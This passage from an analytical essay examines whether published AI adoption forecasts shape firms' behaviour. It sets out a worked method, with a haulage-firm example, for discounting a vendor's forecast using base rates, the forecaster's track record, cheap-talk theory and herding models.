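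This is fairly good evidence that the early forecasts had little effect on their own. It is weaker evidence about the later ones, because Goldman's and McKinsey's estimates for generative AI appeared within months of ChatGPT, and their effects are hard to separate from ChatGPT's.

The Census Bureau's two-weekly figures allow a finer test, but they are noisy. American adoption rose by an average of 0.3 percentage points per survey in the year to November 2026, while a single result could differ from the last by more than a point. A forecast would have to change adoption very quickly for its effect to be visible. Adoption was 18.2% when Citrini's frightening scenario appeared on 22 February 2026, and it had risen to 19.8% by early April. If the scenario deterred some firms, the effect was too small to see in these figures.

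Changes in survey wording can also hide any effect a publication has on adoption. In September 2025 the investment company Apollo published a chart, based on Census Bureau data, that appeared to show large companies using AI less. It is hard to tell whether the chart made other companies hesitate, because the Bureau changed its survey question two months later. Among firms with at least 250 employees, the reported rate of AI use went from about 12% under the old wording to about 30% under the new.

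Another approach is to compare firms that saw a forecast with similar firms that did not. The experiments with firms made this kind of comparison and are the best evidence of influence so far, though few used forecasts and none used a vendor's forecast.

Without an experiment, a researcher could compare firms that subscribe to Gartner with firms that don't. But large firms are probably more likely to subscribe, and they adopt more AI anyway. According to Willison's averages, 40.7% of American firms with at least 250 employees used AI in October 2026, against 23.3% of those with fewer than five. Comparing firms of the same size would help, but a firm that pays for advice on technology is probably also more interested in it. A better approach would use an accidental difference in publication dates, such as a report that comes out in English months before its Italian translation.

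The most direct comparison is between private and public forecasts, a distinction drawn by Grunberg and Modigliani. A forecaster could predict AI use in 200 industries, publish 100 of the predictions chosen at random and keep the rest private. Suppose the forecasts are on average ten points above what firms expect. If adoption ends up two points higher in the published industries than in the others, the pass-through is 0.2. If there is no difference, the forecasts either did not reach firms or did not affect their adoption, and any that came true did so because the forecaster was well informed.

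Leaks between industries would make the effect look smaller than it is, since a hotel chain that reads a forecast for restaurants may draw its own conclusions. Nobody seems to have run such a test for AI. Firms' answers to the Census Bureau are the nearest thing to private forecasts, but each firm controls the outcome it is predicting and may have read the published forecasts first. A consultancy could run the test more easily than a university because it already makes forecasts by industry, but it would risk showing clients that its published forecasts have no effect, or that they come true mainly because they are published.

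## How to discount an AI forecast

Until someone runs that test, readers have to judge published AI forecasts from what they can find out themselves. Suppose a consultancy that installs AI agents forecasts that 60% of haulage firms will use them by the end of 2028, and a manager at a haulage firm is deciding whether to buy them. Five steps turn the 60% into an estimate the manager can use. An official drafting a strategy or a journalist writing a headline can follow the same steps.

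### Is it a forecast?

The manager should first find out whether the 60% is a forecast of adoption or an estimate of potential. If the consultancy wrote that 60% of haulage firms "could benefit" from agents, the claim includes no date by which it could be proved wrong, and it is no guide to what rivals will do.

A forecast needs a date, a definition of use and a survey to test it against. The definition can matter more than the date. A forecast that 60% of American businesses will use AI by 2028 is bold by the Census Bureau's count, which was 25% in November 2026, but already nearly true by Ramp's payment records, which put the share at 56%. Sarma and colleagues found the same problem in forecasts of very advanced AI. In one survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour.

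The manager can ask the consultancy which survey would prove its forecast right or wrong. If the consultancy can't name one, the manager can skip the remaining steps and treat the 60% as advertising.

### The base rate

The base rate is the adoption the manager would expect without the forecast. The manager can estimate it from the latest official figure for the industry and its recent growth, from how fast earlier haulage software spread, or from firms' own plans. In the Census Bureau's surveys, those plans came within about two percentage points of what firms did six months later. The manager should write the base rate down before opening the consultancy's report, because people tend to anchor on advice and then adjust too little, even when they know the adviser is biased (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011, *The Limits of Transparency*).

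Suppose the base rate is 20%, with a standard deviation of 10 points. The manager would then estimate about a two-in-three chance that adoption will end up between 10% and 30%.

A base rate can be badly wrong when a technology has just changed. Extending the slow growth in EU firms' use of AI between 2021 and 2023 would have given less than half the share that Eurostat found in 2025. A larger standard deviation for the base rate accounts for this risk by giving the forecast more influence in the next steps.

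### The forecaster's record

The manager now subtracts the consultancy's average error. Suppose its last five adoption forecasts were too high by 0, 0, 15, 30 and 30 points. The average is 15 points, so the manager lowers the 60% forecast to 45%.

Subtracting the average does nothing about the spread of those errors, which also have a standard deviation of 15 points. The consultancy may be exactly right this time, or 30 points too high. The manager should therefore move only part of the way from 20% to 45%, and how far depends on how uncertain each number is:

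weight = 10² / (10² + 15²) = 100 / 325 ≈ 0.31

estimate = 20% + 0.31 × (45% − 20%) ≈ 28%

The standard deviation of this estimate is about 8 percentage points, so the manager now thinks there is a two-in-three chance that adoption will be between 19% and 36%.

The calculation gives the consultancy's forecast slightly too much weight. Five forecasts give only a rough idea of the consultancy's average overshoot, and allowing for that cuts the weight to 0.27 and the estimate to 27%. The calculation also assumes that the consultancy knows something the manager doesn't. If both started from the same official statistics, the weight should be lower still. But a manager who is less sure of the base rate, with a standard deviation of 15 points, should give the forecast a weight of one half and expect 32.5%.

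The same forecast of 60% deserves a different discount from forecasters with different records.

| Forecaster's past errors | Corrected forecast | Weight | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 points too high on average, standard deviation 15 | 45% | 0.31 | 28% |
| Right on average, standard deviation 15 | 60% | 0.31 | 32% |
| 15 points too high on average, standard deviation 5 | 45% | 0.80 | 40% |
| No record, so the reader guesses 15 points too high, standard deviation 40 | 45% | 0.06 | 21% |

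A forecaster who always exaggerates by about the same amount is more useful than an erratic one who is right on average, because a reader can correct for a steady exaggeration.

Few AI forecasts have been scored against what happened. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) scored *AI 2027*, a scenario they had helped to write. They found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, and by July 2026 they put it at about 75%. At 75%, an advance that the scenario placed 12 months ahead should take about 16. The 65% figure depended on how they averaged, since counting each prediction separately would have given a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. A reader can lengthen the timelines of AI company heads in the same way, since Todd estimates that their "six months" meant six to 18 months.

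A forecaster's record on one subject may not carry over to another. *AI 2027* overestimated the pace of progress on most measures but underestimated the revenue of the largest AI company.

### Why an interested adviser can be believed only roughly

A consultancy could defeat the subtraction. If it knows that readers take off 15 points, it can add another 15, and readers who notice will take off 30. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows where this escalation leads in a model where an adviser knows the truth, wants the listener to act on a somewhat different figure, and can say anything without penalty. The adviser can't convey the exact figure. At best, the listener learns which of a few ranges it falls in.

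*Lecture 4* (Wolitzky, 2024), from a course at MIT, gives a version simple enough to calculate. Suppose the manager thinks every level of adoption from 0% to 100% is equally likely, and the consultancy wants the manager to act on a figure 15 percentage points above the truth. The consultancy can then credibly send only two messages, "under 20%" and "over 20%". The manager acts on the middle of whichever band the consultancy reports, 10% or 60%.

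The consultancy has no reason to lie about which band the figure falls in. If the true figure is 12%, it would like the manager to act on 27%. If it says "under 20%", the manager acts on 10%, which is 17 points lower than the consultancy would like. If it says "over 20%", the manager acts on 60%, which is 33 points higher, so the consultancy does better by telling the truth. If it could choose between finer bands, such as "10% to 20%" and "20% to 30%", it would gain by picking the higher one, and the manager would stop believing either.

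The bands get wider as the conflict of interest grows. If the consultancy wanted to add only 5 points, it could credibly use three bands, with limits at about 13% and 47%. If it wanted to add 25 points or more, no message would be credible, and the manager should ignore the forecast.

A vendor that only wants to sell as much as possible is in that last position, because it would choose the highest figure whatever the truth. But it may still be credible about which of its products is better. In Wolitzky's example, a seller has two goods and the buyer wants at most one. If the seller only says which is better, the buyer has no reason to doubt it, and the chance of a sale rises from one half to two thirds. A vendor's claim that agents will spread faster in dispatching than in accounting may therefore be more credible than its figure for either. The argument fails if the vendor earns more on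 dispatching software.

People in experiments are less strategic than the theory assumes. In *Numeric vs. Natural Language Messages in Experimental Cheap Talk Games* (Minozzi and Woon, 2025), 74 people, mostly students, played a game in pairs. One player saw a hidden number between −100 and 100 and sent a message to the other, who then chose a number. The receiver earned most by matching the hidden number, and the sender earned most if the choice was 40 or 80 points higher. With a gap of 80, the theory predicts that messages will convey nothing. Yet across all rounds, receivers' choices correlated with the hidden numbers, at 0.47 when senders picked a number and 0.64 when they wrote in their own words.

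Minozzi and Woon report that senders in such games tend to add an amount to the true value, which lets receivers infer more than the theory predicts. This supports subtracting the usual overshoot. But the amount senders add is unstable, and a consultancy has had more practice at exaggerating than a student, so the manager should recalculate the overshoot with each new result.

The setting of the decision matters too. Loewenstein and colleagues describe an experiment in which advisers could earn a prize by recommending the worse of two gambles. Of the people who got the bad advice, 52% followed it when the prize was hidden and 81% when it was disclosed. Fewer people followed the advice if they had time to think or could choose in private, so it is better for the manager to decide without the consultant in the room. An unbiased second opinion, seen at the same time, helped only when the conflicted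 advice was clearly biased and people knew which adviser had the conflict.

### What rivals will do

The last step is to estimate how other haulage firms will react to the forecast. If they expected 20% adoption, the forecast of 60% is 40 points higher. With a pass-through of 0.2, about the figure from the euro-area experiment, their reaction would add 8 points and raise the manager's estimate from 28% to 36%.

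Eight points is an upper limit because the 0.2 came from measured figures and describes budgets more than the number of adopters. If people gave the forecast the weight that Japanese respondents gave expert forecasts, the reaction would be less than one point.

By adding 8 points, the manager may also be counting readers' response twice. This happens if the consultancy allowed for that response when it arrived at 60%. It also happens if the consultancy's earlier forecasts moved the market in the same way, because the outcomes the manager used to calculate the overshoot then already include that effect. Adding the full 8 points makes sense only if the consultancy ignored its own influence and this forecast is getting much more attention than the earlier ones.

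Even an invented forecast can help a manager predict what rivals will do. If the consultancy had made up the 60%, the manager would learn nothing from it about whether agents work in haulage, but could still expect it to lead some rivals to buy agents.

Whether the manager should follow those rivals depends on why their purchases matter. Suppose agents become worth buying only once 30% of rivals use them, because large customers will then start sending orders that only agents can handle quickly. Buying doesn't make sense if 28% of rivals use agents, but it does at 36%, even if the manager knows that the forecast was wrong and that rivals are buying because of it. Because rivals' reaction to the forecast is so uncertain, a manager who would lose little by waiting should wait and watch the measured adoption figures.

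If agents would only cut the firm's own invoicing costs, rivals' purchases matter only as evidence that the agents work. They are good evidence only if the rivals ran their own tests rather than copying each other. In 1992, Abhijit Banerjee, and separately Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch, showed how sensible firms can make the same mistake by copying each other.

Suppose each firm runs a trial that gives the right answer two times in three, and firms decide in turn, seeing earlier decisions but not earlier trials. The first two firms get good results and buy. The third gets a bad result but buys too, reasoning that two good trials outweigh one bad one. Every later firm is in the same position and also buys, so these purchases reveal nothing about the firms' own trials. If the system is in fact useless, the first two trials will both give the wrong answer one time in nine,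 and a herd of buyers will eventually form one time in five.

A forecast can set off the same process without any trials, if readers take 60% adoption to mean that 60 firms in 100 have found agents worthwhile. The manager can ask other firms, or the suppliers they share, whether those firms tested the agents or bought them after reading the same report. Agreement among forecasters calls for the same caution, because Sarma and colleagues warn that forecasters and AI laboratories share social networks and incentives, so their errors are probably similar.

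### Where scepticism fails

Simply halving every AI forecast would have worked very badly for AI's abilities since 2024, because most of those forecasts were already too low. In 2025 Todd predicted that AI would score 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a hard programming test, by the end of 2026. His forecast was well above the average of the experts, superforecasters and members of the public on the same panel, but AI reached 53% a year early. Todd also recalls that in July 2025 Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, was one of the few people to foresee AI's breakthroughs in mathematics, and that the AI critic Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy".

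The procedure avoids this mistake because a record can show that past forecasts were too low as well as too high. If a panel's forecasts of test scores have been 20 points too low on average, the third step adds 20 points. Points are sometimes the wrong unit, though. Todd notes that where progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%. In such cases, a reader will correct a forecast more accurately by measuring past errors as ratios or in months.

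Very bold predictions have a worse record. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) scores what the site considers the loudest public claims about AI. Of the five it had settled by September 2026, only one was a hit. The four misses were Hinton's about radiologists and three about 2025, including one that AI would write 90% of code. Five forecasts chosen for their loudness are a small and unrepresentative sample, and the site names no author. But a claim that became famous for being extreme is more likely than an ordinary one to be too high, so readers should expect it to overshoot by more.

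Scepticism has also been justified about AI's effects on output and employment, which most forecasters correctly expected to be small by now. A forecaster therefore needs at least three separate track records, covering what AI can do, how many firms use it and how it affects the economy.

### Markets, panels and AI forecasters

The manager could also look for a forecaster with no agents to sell, such as a prediction market. Traders there buy contracts that pay, say, $1 if an event happens, so a price of 30 cents implies a chance of roughly 30%, and anyone who knows better can profit by correcting it. These markets grew into a multi-billion-dollar industry within a year, according to *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026). But they cover only a small selection of questions of general interest, so the manager is unlikely to find one on haulage. The rules for settling them can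 also catch readers out, as Alexander complains in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026).

Hiring a team of superforecasters to answer the question costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. AI forecasting systems will now answer almost any question, and some are about as good as the best human forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 1 December 2026) reports that ten professionals beat a team of the ten best AI systems on the forecasting site Metaculus by 0.26 points per question, a lead too small to distinguish from luck. A year earlier the gap had been 20 points. A team of all 274 systems lost to the professionals by 12 points, so a buyer should choose systems by their published scores rather than average all the available ones.

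*Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that another test, by the Forecasting Research Institute, also found no significant difference between AI systems and skilled people. De Neufville works with a company that makes such systems, but both organisations publish their scores.

The good scores come from questions about things like elections and may not extend to questions about AI itself. Alexander writes that in summer 2026 the best human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. In September, OpenAI published its agents' computer-checked solution to one. AI researchers know the technology better but may not be good at forecasting. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, in which experts did no better than other people. They see no evidence yet on whether expertise in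 AI or in forecasting matters more.

The manager most wants to know whether buying agents would raise the firm's profits. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year ago, they were much worse at questions of the form "if this happens, how likely is that?" Such questions can mislead people too. Firms that buy agents may be more profitable in 2028 because firms with spare money are more likely to buy them. Alexander suggests that forecasters could better estimate the purchase's effect by specifying many other conditions, such as last year's profits, and changing only whether the firm buys. One company already tries something similar, but nobody has studied how well it works.

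The manager can use these alternatives alongside the consultancy's figure, weighting each one by its record in the same way. Suppose an AI system whose errors average zero, with a standard deviation of 10 points, forecasts 30%. Combining that forecast with the base rate and the corrected 45% gives 29%. The estimate hardly moves, but its standard deviation falls from about 8 points to 6.

### What forecasters could publish

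Readers can discount a forecast less when the forecaster gives them something they can check. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts two extremes that economists have studied. In cheap talk, which Crawford and Sobel modeled, advisers can lie freely, while in verifiable disclosure they can keep quiet but cannot lie. A forecast for 2028 is close to cheap talk until 2028, but readers can already verify a list of old forecasts and their outcomes.

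Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed in 1981 that when advisers can only disclose or keep quiet, silence is informative. Suppose four consultancies overshoot by 0, 10, 20 and 30 points on average, and readers who can't tell them apart subtract 15 from each. The two most accurate gain by publishing their records. Readers then subtract 25 from the two that stay silent, so the one that overshoots by 20 gains by publishing too, and readers can infer that the last one overshoots by 30. Few consultancies publish such records, probably because readers don't hold silence against them. Readers could assume that a forecaster without a record is as unreliable as the worst one they know.

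Some kinds of information would help readers more than others:

- A named survey, a date and a range with a probability attached, such as "between 35% and 55%, with two chances in three".
- Every earlier forecast on the same subject with its outcome, including the failures, preferably scored by someone else.
- The adoption the forecaster would expect if nobody read the forecast, next to the adoption expected after publication. In terms of the old distinction that Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recall, these are the private and the public prediction. With both, the haulage manager would know whether to add the 8 points.
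- Who paid for the work and who saw the data beforehand.

The last item matters even when nobody has cheated. According to Sarma and colleagues, OpenAI paid for the FrontierMath test and had access to most of its problems and solutions, and the mathematicians who wrote problems for it learned this only on the day OpenAI announced its new model's score. The secrecy gave readers a reason to doubt the score whether or not OpenAI used its access.

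Forecasters could also agree to lose money if their forecasts prove too high. The consultancy could offer to refund a fifth of its fee if an official survey finds that fewer than 45% of haulage firms use agents at the end of 2028. If it privately expected 28%, it would probably have to pay the refund, so a manager who gets this offer at the usual fee has reason to give the forecast more weight.
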